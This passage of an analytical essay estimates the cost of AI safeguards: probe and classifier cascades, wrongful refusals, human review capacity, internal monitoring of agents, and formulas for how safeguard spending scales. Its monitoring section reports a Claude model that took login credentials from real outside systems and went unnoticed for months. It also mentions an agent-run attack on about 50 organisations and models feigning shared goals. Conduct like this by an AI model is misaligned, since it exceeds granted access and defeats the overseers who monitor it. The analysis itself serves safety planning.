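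All these figures are Anthropic's own measurements, and outsiders can't check them without access to its traffic and hardware. They also cover only a narrow group of harms. A developer that wanted equal protection against ten unrelated kinds of harm might need ten probes, each escalating its own 5.5% of traffic. If the escalated exchanges didn't overlap, 55% of traffic would reach the second stage, compute would rise from 3.5 to about 35 on the same scale, and refusals would rise to 0.5%. One classifier trained on several harms could avoid some of these increases, but it might be less accurate on each harm.

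### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar arrangement for a different kind of harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) screened users' messages to the Gemini 2.5 Flash model for cyberattack requests. They did not screen the model's replies. Cyberattack requests are difficult to detect because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to defend one.

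The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. The table compares the probe the team selected for further tests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier.

| Measure | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
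| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both classifiers look better on weighted error than they perform against attackers, because the measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible for choosing a threshold, since attacks are rare and a service can't keep interrupting its ordinary users. But a classifier can score well on it and still miss a quarter of the attacks that unfold over several turns. The probe also did worst on the attacks a determined attacker would choose, so the two safeguards in the price comparison are not equally good.

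The team then combined the two. The system accepted the probe's decision when the probe's score was clearly low or clearly high, and sent only the cases in between to Flash. This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which under the formula implies that about 2% of requests went to Flash. The setting with the lowest error used Flash more often. The paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the cost there was between a twelfth and a thirty-third of Flash's. The error estimates for most settings overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving in cost is too large to be due to chance.

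### Wrongly refused requests

When a classifier stops a harmless request, the user loses an answer and some time, and the developer may lose a customer. At a fixed refusal rate, these losses grow in proportion to the number of requests and barely show in the developer's accounts, as with the false alarms in agent monitoring.

Some of these refusals are correct, but the published rates count correct refusals together with mistaken ones. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the 0.38% increase as falling on harmless queries, although the paper measured it on a random sample of traffic. That description is probably close to accurate. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier caught them all, only 10,000 of the production system's 500,000 refusals per billion exchanges would be correct.

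Suppose the main model costs one cent per exchange, the rebuilt 2025 design adds 24%, and each wrong refusal wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time. Over a billion exchanges, the 2025 design would use $2.4 million of compute and waste up to $730,000 of users' time. The production system would use $84,000 of compute and waste up to $500,000 of users' time. Wrong refusals would rise from less than a quarter of the combined cost to about six-sevenths. At these prices, a developer that already uses a probe should work next on reducing wrong refusals, since even free compute would save only $84,000.

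An average rate can also hide how much the burden varies between users. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. Google DeepMind's probe wrongly flagged harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. If all of a 0.05% refusal rate fell on the 1% of exchanges that concern chemistry or biology, people working in those fields would see one request in 20 refused. Those people include vaccine researchers and others who might use AI most productively.

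Agents make the problem worse because one refusal can interrupt a long task. If a task takes 200 exchanges and each has an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 9.5% of tasks will have at least one. In practice, refusals would cluster in tasks on sensitive subjects, so most users would see a lower rate than this and some would see a much higher one.

Developers can reduce refusals by raising the threshold, but then more harmful exchanges get through. A better option is to add a very careful third check to the cascade, which is affordable because so few exchanges would need it. If this third stage cost 20 times as much per exchange as the second and read only the 0.05% of exchanges that the system was about to refuse, it would add 0.01 to the cost of 0.055, an increase of less than a fifth. The affected users would wait a little longer, which most would presumably prefer to a refusal.

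### Does screening get cheaper with size?

For a fixed design and a steady mix of traffic, screening compute grows in proportion to volume, which means a crowding exponent of 1. A service a tenth of the size with the same classifiers would use about the same compute per exchange. The fall from 100 to 3.5 came from a cascade, a probe and newer models, none of which required more users. If volume then doubled every ten months, as ChatGPT's weekly users did, total screening compute would take about four years to return to its level before the fall.

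The mix of traffic may change, and a cascade with a probe is particularly sensitive to such changes. Its first stage uses almost no compute, so its cost depends almost entirely on the share of exchanges escalated. If volume doubled and that share rose from 5.5% to 8%, perhaps because the service had become popular with chemists or attackers, screening compute would rise to 2.9 times its original level. The older cascade would be less affected. Its expensive first stage processes every exchange, so doubling the escalated share from 10% to 20% would raise its cost per exchange by less than a quarter.

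Hardware provides a modest economy of scale, because a chip uses less energy per user when it serves several at once. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran a small language model on one Nvidia B300 processor. The energy per token fell from 994 millijoules with one user to 382 with eight and 347 with sixteen. Most of the saving was therefore reached with eight simultaneous users, which even a fairly small service can have. The test measured only token generation, while a screening classifier mostly processes input, so the saving for screening could be different. The paper comes from a company that is designing a rival chip, but these figures don't depend on the estimates for that chip, which has not been manufactured yet.

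Deployment size matters more for the cost of design, which does not rise with use and so is spread over more exchanges as a deployment grows. To build its probes, Google DeepMind ran an automated search through about 2,500 candidate designs. It also found that training on very long requests cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and it looked for designs that could be trained on short requests and still work on long ones. Anthropic tested its production system with more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers and offered bounties of up to $35,000.

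At the invented prices above, moving from the rebuilt 2025 design to the production system saves about 0.23 cents per exchange. If the research behind it cost $5 million, it would pay for itself after about 2.2 billion exchanges. A service with 100 billion exchanges a month would recover the money in less than a day. One with 100 million a month would need almost two years, and would probably have replaced the model by then. Large developers therefore have much more reason to look for such savings, even though the saving per exchange is the same for a service of any size.

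Smaller developers can copy a published design without repeating the research. They still have to train a new probe for each model, because a probe's weights fit only the activations of the model it was trained on. This training is cheap. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't see the activations, so it has to rely on the model's owner to run the probe or pay for a separate classifier to read every exchange.

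## Can human review keep up with growing use?

A classifier can block an exchange automatically, but developers still want people to review some cases, such as an account that may belong to a criminal or an agent that may have exceeded its permissions. Smaller classifiers and cheaper chips lower the cost of automated checks, but reviewers don't read any faster from one year to the next. New reviewers also take time to recruit and train, especially in subjects like chemistry, where few people can judge the hard cases. If hiring takes six months and the volume of cases doubles every ten months, a developer has to hire today for about 50% more work than it has now.

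### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service handles one billion exchanges a day and its detectors flag 0.05% of them, or 500,000, for human review. (These numbers are invented, as are those in later examples unless the text names a source.) At three minutes per flag, the reviews take 25,000 hours a day, or about 3,100 eight-hour shifts. At $40 an hour, they cost $1 million a day, about twelve times the $84,000 it would cost to screen all one billion exchanges with the most efficient system in the previous section.

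If one exchange in a million is harmful and the detectors catch 90% of those, only 900 of the 500,000 flags, or 0.18%, are correct. The detectors are quite accurate, but harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

| | 1 billion exchanges a day | 10 billion, same flag rate | 10 billion, same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
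| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Flags a day | 500,000 | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Eight-hour shifts a day | 3,125 | 31,250 | 3,125 |
| Harmful exchanges a day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True flags, if detectors catch 90% | 900 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| True flags as a share of all flags | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1.8% |

To handle ten times the traffic with the same staff, the developer has to cut the share of traffic that gets flagged by 90%. Raising the detectors' threshold would do that immediately, but some of the 9,000 true flags would disappear along with the false ones. Keeping all the true flags requires better detectors, and even then they would miss 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, up from 100. To keep misses at 100 a day, as the constant-total standard requires, the detectors would have to catch 99% of harmful exchanges while flagging a tenth as large a share of traffic.

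Because true flags are rare, it is also hard to tell whether reviewers are doing their job. A reviewer who reads 160 flags a shift sees a true one about every three and a half shifts, so someone who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 99.82% of the time. Managers can catch this by planting known harmful cases among the flags, though this gives reviewers somewhat more to read.

### Waiting times near full capacity

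Flags arrive unevenly, so reviewers need some spare time to absorb the busy periods. For a single reviewer, with flags arriving at random and handling times that vary widely, queueing theory gives the average wait before a flag gets attention as

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy. With three-minute flags, the wait is 12 minutes at 80% busy, 27 minutes at 90%, 57 minutes at 95% and almost five hours at 99%. Going from 80% to 95% takes only 19% more flags, but it makes the wait nearly five times as long.

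Larger review teams need proportionally less spare capacity, because one reviewer is often free when another is busy. A common rule of thumb is that a workload that would keep R reviewers busy around the clock needs about R + √R of them if most flags are to get immediate attention. A workload of 100 therefore needs 110 reviewers and one of 10,000 needs 10,100, so the spare capacity falls from 10% to 1%. This economy of scale is small, and it leaves larger teams less able to absorb unexpected increases. If flags rise by 5%, the smaller team can still cope, but the larger one is 400 reviewers short and its backlog grows every day.

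A backlog may not show up in the usual statistics, because reviewers still close as many cases as before and find the same share of them harmful. Only the age of the cases changes. Meanwhile, a fraudster whose account is waiting for review can keep using it. Managers can also shorten the queue by having reviewers read less carefully or skip some cases, and then even the waiting time looks normal.

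### What happened when a company doubled its code output

Code review shows how an organization reacts when work grows faster than its capacity to check it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally read before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

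The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in the review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
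| Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) as a share of pull requests | – | slightly lower |

These shares, applied to the growth in volume, imply that reviews with written comments rose by roughly two-thirds, only a little faster than the number of reviewers, while pull requests that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. So each reviewer did about as much careful reading as before, and the extra pull requests went to AI or got a quick approval.

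Delays followed the pattern queueing theory predicts until the company changed what went into the review queue. For changes that received a human review with comments, the time within which 90% were finished rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful review, so the fall does not show that review had recovered.

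He and colleagues interpret the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study provides even less evidence about rare, serious harms. If one change in a million were dangerous, the whole data set would contain 0.2 of them on average, and the revert rate would look the same whether or not reviewers could catch them. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that overloaded reviewers read less than it is that they can do so safely.

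This was a single company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder change across 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before coding agents came into use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in repositories active throughout. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those without AI. Reduced attention per line therefore seems more widespread than a collapse in the share of code that gets any review.

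Evidence from coding agents is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests that people made with AI had no outside review or comment, but it covers a single point in time, so it can't show that rising volume was the cause. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, and that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. At He's company, by contrast, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The type of task may explain the difference, since a small, well-defined change is quick to check. If so, the review time per flag, three minutes in the example, would depend on what people ask AI to do, and would probably rise as agents took on longer tasks.

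### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a general explanation for why companies check less as they automate more. In its model, the cost of performing a task with AI falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of human verification rises. This is because it takes longer to find out whether longer tasks worked, and experts who can judge them are scarce. Companies then have a growing incentive to deploy work that nobody has verified, which allows hidden risks to build up.

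Suppose an agent completes a task for $20 and an expert checks it for another $20. If the agent's price falls to $1, checking accounts for 95% of the bill, and skipping it becomes by far the easiest way to save money. If 2% of tasks contain an error that costs the company $500, the expected loss is $10 per task. That is less than the $20 check, so a company counting only its own losses would skip it. It would skip even more checks if customers or strangers bore part of the loss.

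He's company doesn't fit the model neatly. Its spending per pull request on one AI coding tool rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, so automation was not getting cheaper in terms of what the company paid. Careful review became rarer anyway, and a shortage of reviewers' time was apparently enough to cause this.

Human code review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If review had taken a fifth of the original time and everything else became eight times faster, output could rise only 3.3-fold, so an eightfold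 increase would require faster review or less of it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI oversee their own agents

Software does most of the checking at Anthropic, and few cases reach a person, according to the company's figures from September 2026. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal research platform at any time in August, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screened every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system looks for problems afterward. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

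People therefore see one flagged transcript in 2,000. Reading all 100,000 for three minutes each would take 125 full-time staff, while spending two hours on each of the 50 cases takes fewer than three. If Anthropic kept the number at 50 while its agents doubled, human review would take no more staff time, but the share of flags that people read would halve. These figures measure effort, not how many of the other 99,950 transcripts would have worried a person or how many blocks were correct.

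An earlier case suggests that a limited review can miss a serious incident. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times*, writes that Anthropic first reviewed 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and missed an incident in which a version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taken login credentials from real outside systems. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. People would have needed 460,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts at three minutes each, so a search on this scale is practical only with automated review.

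Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should pause the activity behind a top-priority alert unless they can show within that time that the alarm is false. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity, so the two periods could total an hour. Anthropic's figures work out to about 45 decisions an hour per agent, so an agent working at that pace could do a lot before anyone stopped it.

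With an ordinary queue, harm continues while a case waits. OpenAI's rule limits the wait, so overload leads to lost work instead. Suppose one team investigates alerts one at a time, taking 20 minutes on average but sometimes much longer. It would miss the deadline on about 22% of false alarms if each arrived when the team was free, 47% if the team were busy half the time, and 74% if it were busy 80% of the time. As alerts multiplied, more harmless research would stop, and staff would feel more pressure to declare an alarm false. The rule also depends on people pausing the work, which would be harder if it meant interrupting an important training run.

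Anthropic has accepted similar delays. In 2026, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, then kept some closed until staff could review them manually, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### What sampling, AI review and high-stakes review miss

A developer that can't hire enough reviewers has to choose which cases its reviewers read. The table uses the earlier example of a service with 10 billion exchanges a day. It assumes that an AI reviewer passes 1% of flags to people, including 90% of the true ones, and that high-stakes cases make up 10% of flags and 30% of harmful exchanges.

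| What people read | Shifts a day | Harmful exchanges found | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 31,250 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| A random tenth of flags | 3,125 | 900 | 9,100 |
| Flags an AI reviewer passes on | 313 | 8,100 | 1,900 |
| High-stakes flags only | 3,125 | 2,700 | 7,300 |

Random sampling is a poor way to stop individual harms, since reading a tenth of the flags finds only a tenth of the true ones. It works better against repeat offenders. At that rate, a reviewer has an 88% chance of reading at least one exchange from someone with 20 flagged exchanges, compared with 10% for someone with a single flag. Sampling is also good for estimating how common a problem is, because the precision depends on how many cases people read and hardly at all on total volume.

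AI review saves the most labor in this example, but the result depends on how much the AI reviewer misses. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. On one model, Claude Fable 5, it identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If that rate means 1% of harmless conversations, a service with a billion conversations a day would get about 10 million false alarms a day, far too many for people to read, so the flags would have to go to another automated stage. The 78% also excludes harmful conversations that both systems missed, and there could be many of these if the systems have similar weaknesses.

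Checking an AI reviewer by hand is also expensive. In the example, it wrongly clears 900 true flags a day, among almost five million cleared flags. To find 100 of them by random sampling, people would have to read about 550,000 cleared flags, which would take about 3,400 shifts. This cost doesn't rise with volume. The developer doesn't have to repeat the check every day, but does have to repeat it whenever the AI reviewer changes substantially. Planting known harmful cases is much cheaper, but it only tests for harms somebody has already thought of.

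Having people review only high-stakes actions, such as payments or changes to security settings, misses a smaller share of the damage than of the failures. If a high-stakes failure does 20 times as much damage as any other, this method misses about 19% of total damage. The AI reviewer misses the same share with a tenth of the staff, provided its mistakes aren't mostly in the serious cases. A developer worried about those cases might still prefer human reviewers.

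This approach also requires the developer to recognize a high-stakes action as it happens, which is difficult if an attacker divides the work into harmless-looking steps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Longer tasks let attackers spread an attack over more steps, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, its coding agent, was working on its own for longer.

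Anthropic's response, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, looks for patterns across many requests and sends each suspected threat to the customer's own security team. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations. Customers may resolve these cases faster than Anthropic could, since they know what they asked their agents to do. But they lose the advantage of a shared team. By the rule of thumb above, 100 customers with enough work for one reviewer each would need about 200 reviewers in total, while a single shared team would need 110. Small companies may have no security team, so alerts sent to them could go unread.

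## How fast must spending grow if total harm may not rise?

When the service in the review example grew tenfold, its detectors had to catch 99% of harmful exchanges instead of 90% to keep the number of misses the same. Any service under the constant-total standard must likewise cut its failure rate to a tenth when its volume grows tenfold. The cost depends on how far uses share the protection and on how steeply failures fall as spending rises. With a formula for each, we can work out how fast spending must grow. We derive the answer below from standard assumptions, some of them doubtful, rather than from measurements.

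### The crowding formula

The sharing formula introduced earlier is E = S / N^γ, where S is total spending, N is volume, and E is the effective spending behind each use. Economists developed it to study town services. In *Estimating the publicness of local government services* (1995), Means and Mehay trace it to Borcherding and Deacon's *The demand for the services of non-federal governments* (1972) and Bergstrom and Goodman's *Private Demands for Public Goods* (1973).

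Brueckner (1981), in *Congested, Excludable Public Goods*, explains the idea with police protection. S is the size of the police force, and E is the number of officers effectively protecting each house. One patrol car protects many houses at once, so γ is below 1. If an occasional patrol deters burglars, a small force can protect a large town, but bolder burglars require more frequent patrols and push γ toward 1. For fire protection, Brueckner estimated a γ of about 0.25, so a town ten times as large would need only 1.8 times as much fire protection to keep each resident equally safe.

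### Spending when failures follow a power law

Suppose the failure rate falls as a power of effective spending:

p = A / E^β

A is a constant, and β measures how steep the curve is. Doubling effective spending halves the failure rate at β = 1, cuts it by three-quarters at β = 2, and by only 29% at β = 0.5. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this form for AI accidents. In its model, the probability of an accident falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, and the number of accidents grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Gordon and Loeb proposed a mathematically identical formula for security breaches in 2002.

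Putting the crowding formula into the power law gives

p = A × N^(γβ) / S^β

For p to stay the same, S must grow as N^γ, which is the constant-rate result from earlier. Total harm is N × p × h, so

H = A × h × N^(1 + γβ) / S^β

For H to stay the same, S^β must grow as N^(1 + γβ). Taking the root gives the growth in spending under the constant-total standard:

S grows as N^(γ + 1/β)

In the exponent, γ accounts for the cost of extending existing protection to more uses, and 1/β accounts for the cost of making every use safer. The table shows how many times larger the safeguard budget must be after volume grows tenfold.

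| Crowding exponent | Constant rate, any β | Constant total, β = 2 | Constant total, β = 1 | Constant total, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (one budget protects all uses) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| γ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 |
| γ = 1 (each use needs its own spending) | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |

The exponent γ + 1/β is the cost elasticity under the constant-total standard. A fully shared safeguard (γ = 0) has increasing returns to scale when β is greater than 1, constant returns when β equals 1, and decreasing returns when β is less than 1. A safeguard with γ = 0.5 has increasing returns only when β is greater than 2. At γ = 1, returns are decreasing however large β is. Spending must already grow in proportion to volume just to extend the existing protection, so any improvement raises the cost per use.

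Per-use safeguards can therefore become very expensive. OpenAI's monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored. If monitoring has γ = 1 and β = 1, then after tenfold growth it would have to use twice as much compute as the work to keep total harm from rising.

Technical progress also offsets less growth under this standard. Anthropic's cut in screening compute to 3.5% of its earlier level would offset a 29-fold rise in volume if the harm rate is held constant, but only a 5.3-fold rise if total harm is held constant and β = 1. With volume doubling every ten months, the saving would offset growth for about two years instead of four.

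### Independent layers

A power law is a fairly pessimistic assumption, because each halving of the failure rate multiplies the required spending by the same factor. The alternative is an exponential curve, on which each halving adds the same amount of spending:

p = p₀ × e^(−kE)

Here p₀ is the failure rate without safeguards and k measures how effective the spending is. Independent layers of protection produce this curve. If each layer stops 90% of the harmful attempts that reach it, one layer lets through 10%, two let through 1%, and three let through 0.1%. When volume grows tenfold, the developer needs only one more layer to keep total harm constant.

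If the service started with three layers of equal cost and every use shared them, adding a fourth would raise spending by a third. If every layer had to read every exchange, the developer would pay for four layers instead of three on ten times the volume, so spending would rise 13-fold, and returns would still decrease, but only slightly. Under a power law with β = 1, spending would rise 10-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second.

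The elasticity on an exponential curve is γ + 1/(kE). With three layers, kE is about 6.9, so the constant-total standard adds only 0.14 to the elasticity, and it adds less with every further layer. It is therefore reasonable to expect a constant total to cost little more than a constant rate if the layers are independent, but not under a power law.

### Layers that share a weakness

Layers rarely fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

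To judge which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals. The techniques that are cheap to add to current training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. All but one of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalized from its safety training in a dangerous way. These findings are the researchers' own judgments, which they call exploratory, and cover training methods rather than screening or monitoring.

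Similar problems can arise when one company's models build, guard and test the same system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that models from the same source share blind spots, and cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. The degree of correlation varies, though. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, even though the company trained both for the same task.

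If all the layers share even a small weakness, adding more layers can't reduce the failure rate below a certain minimum. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is a harmful attempt, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past every layer, however many there are. Each layer stops 90% of the other attempts. The next table shows the largest monthly volume the service can handle without exceeding 2,000 failures.

| Layers | Largest volume, independent layers | Largest volume, shared weakness |
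|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 million | 182 million |
| 3 | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| 4 | 20 billion | 1.82 billion |
| 5 | 200 billion | 1.98 billion |

With the shared weakness, the failure rate can't fall below one per million exchanges, so the service can never handle more than 2 billion. The general limit is

N_max = H / (p_f × h)

where H is the total harm allowed and p_f is the floor. As volume approaches the limit, the required spending rises without bound. Beyond it, no amount of spending on the same kinds of safeguard will meet the standard. The developer has to reduce use, at least of the riskiest kinds, or reduce the harm each failure causes. Halving h doubles the limit. An agent that can spend $50 without approval does less damage when it fails than one that can spend $5,000, even if it fails just as often.

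A new safeguard that doesn't share the weakness would lower the floor, so research into unfamiliar methods can be worth more than another copy of a good safeguard. Dung and Mai similarly recommend prioritizing techniques with uncorrelated failures, even over some that fail less often.

A developer with a small service might not notice the shared weakness. With two layers, it reduces the largest volume by only 9%, which could easily be too small to detect given the uncertainty about how well each layer works, but with five layers the reduction is 99%.

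### How hard cases change the curve

The same safeguards can produce the exponential curve, the power law or the floor, depending on how much harmful attempts differ in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows how this works for language models that repeatedly attempt problems. For a single problem, a measure of the remaining failures falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it falls as a power law, because the easy problems are soon solved and the average then depends on the hardest ones. One model in the data had no tail of very hard problems, and its average didn't follow a power law.

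The same mathematics can apply to safeguards. Suppose effective spending E stops each type of attack exponentially, at a rate k that differs between types. If all types had the same k, the overall failure rate would be exponential. If k is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of attacks that get through is

(1 − e^(−E)) / E

which is close to 1/E once E is large, a power law with β = 1. If some attacks have a k of exactly zero, spending never stops them, and they form a floor.

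A developer may therefore see excellent returns at first, while its safeguards are removing easy attacks, and much poorer returns later. If it estimated k from the early results, it would budget for one more layer with each tenfold rise in volume and would run far short of money. The steepness of the later curve depends on how many attacks are nearly unstoppable, which is hard to estimate from the early results.

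### The chance of at least one catastrophe

For an irreversible catastrophe, the aim is to limit the chance of at least one failure. If each of N uses independently carries a risk p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a billion uses and a one-in-a-billion risk per use, it is 63%. The average number of failures is one, because the 26% chance of two or more offsets the 37% chance of none.

To bring the chance down to 1% at the same volume, the risk per use has to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 100 billion. That would take two more independent layers like those described above, or 100 times as much shared spending on a power law with β = 1. Keeping the chance at 1% would then take another layer or another tenfold increase in spending for each further tenfold rise in volume. If the risk per use could not fall below one in ten billion, the chance would be at least 9.5% at a billion uses and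 at least 63% at ten billion.

When the chance of at least one failure is already high, better safeguards reduce it very little. With ten billion uses and a one-in-a-billion risk of failure per use, at least one failure is 99.995% likely. Halving the risk per use lowers that chance only to 99.3%, although the expected number of failures falls from ten to five. The expected number is the better measure for a disaster that society could survive and might suffer again, but the chance of at least one failure is the better measure for human extinction, because only the first failure matters.

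The total risk of failure can also rise while visible failures become less common. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models government systems in which some failures are visible weaknesses and others pass every formal check. As a system grows, the visible weaknesses can shrink while opportunities for hidden failures increase. For example, suppose the chance of a visible failure falls from 10% to 5%, and the expected number of hidden ones rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The chance of at least one failure of either kind then rises from about 14% to 22%. The paper derives the conditions for this mathematically but doesn't show how often they occur.

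### Can one curve describe many safeguards?

A single γ and β can describe several safeguards exactly if harm occurs only when all of them fail and they fail independently. Suppose safety training, which all uses share, has β = 1.5, and screening, which every exchange needs separately, has β = 0.5. Spending three-quarters of the budget on training then achieves any given failure rate at the lowest cost. With this split, the pair behaves like one safeguard with γ = 0.25 and β = 2, and keeping total harm constant while deployment grows tenfold requires 5.6 times the spending.

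Strengthening one safeguard doesn't make up for weakness in another when they block separate routes to harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that safeguards can sometimes compensate for one another, but if a critical barrier fails, it can open a route that improvements elsewhere cannot close. For example, better screening for weapons questions doesn't stop an agent from deleting a customer's files.

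With separate routes, the developer needs a budget for each, and the one with the highest elasticity eventually accounts for most of the spending. Suppose a service spends $9 million on harms with an elasticity of 0.5 and $1 million on a harm with an elasticity of 2. Tenfold growth would raise its costs almost 13-fold, from $10 million to about $128 million, because the $1 million item would grow to $100 million. An estimate based on the service's initial overall elasticity of 0.65 would predict only a 4.5-fold increase.

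Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves a general version of this for the effort needed to keep models safe as they become more capable. When the total effort is a sum of power laws, its slope on a log-log plot rises with model size, so exponents estimated from small models are too low for large ones. In one of Canale's simulations, a fit to the smaller sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, which makes the effort look affordable, but the fastest-growing risk that developers correct has an exponent of 1.15. The theorem also applies to deployment volume, because it requires only that the total be a sum of power laws.

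Sharing a safeguard may also make it less effective. Tsoy's model distinguishes safety training by a model provider, which benefits every company that uses its model, from training by each company on its own data. The provider's data is less effective because it fits each company's tasks less closely. With β = 1, suppose a hundredfold increase in the provider's data reduces failures only as much as a tenfold increase in a company's own data. If the number of companies grew tenfold, each would need a tenth of the earlier failure rate to keep total harm constant. The provider would then need 100 times as much data. If the companies trained separately, each would need 10 times as much, and because there would be 10 times as many companies, their total would also grow 100-fold. Shared spending would therefore grow as fast as separate spending, even though γ = 0 for shared spending.

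The crowding exponent may also change with size. Means and Mehay report the objection that a local park is uncrowded when few people use it but becomes congested as the population grows. Similarly, a team that fixes jailbreaks might serve more users at no extra cost until new jailbreaks arrive faster than it can fix them. Some economists have used more flexible formulas for this reason. One study that used them found that three local services were much more widely shared than earlier estimates suggested, but Means and Mehay argue that such formulas are biased toward finding sharing.

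Brueckner mainly argued that protection needn't be equal for everyone. A town can patrol some neighborhoods more than others, and a developer can concentrate expensive checks on risky exchanges. If 1% of exchanges carry nearly all the risk, reviewing only those could cut the cost of review by about 99%. However, the exponent wouldn't change if the risky share stayed at 1%, because the number of risky exchanges would grow as fast as the service.

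### How stable is β?

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has the best measurements of how a real safeguard improves. Wu and Wei trained probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity and take little compute, on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and one million labeled examples. The error is roughly the chance that a probe ranks a harmless example as more suspicious than a harmful one, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the Qwen2.5 family, the error on a test of true and false statements fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for one 144 times as large, which fits a power law with an exponent of 0.22.

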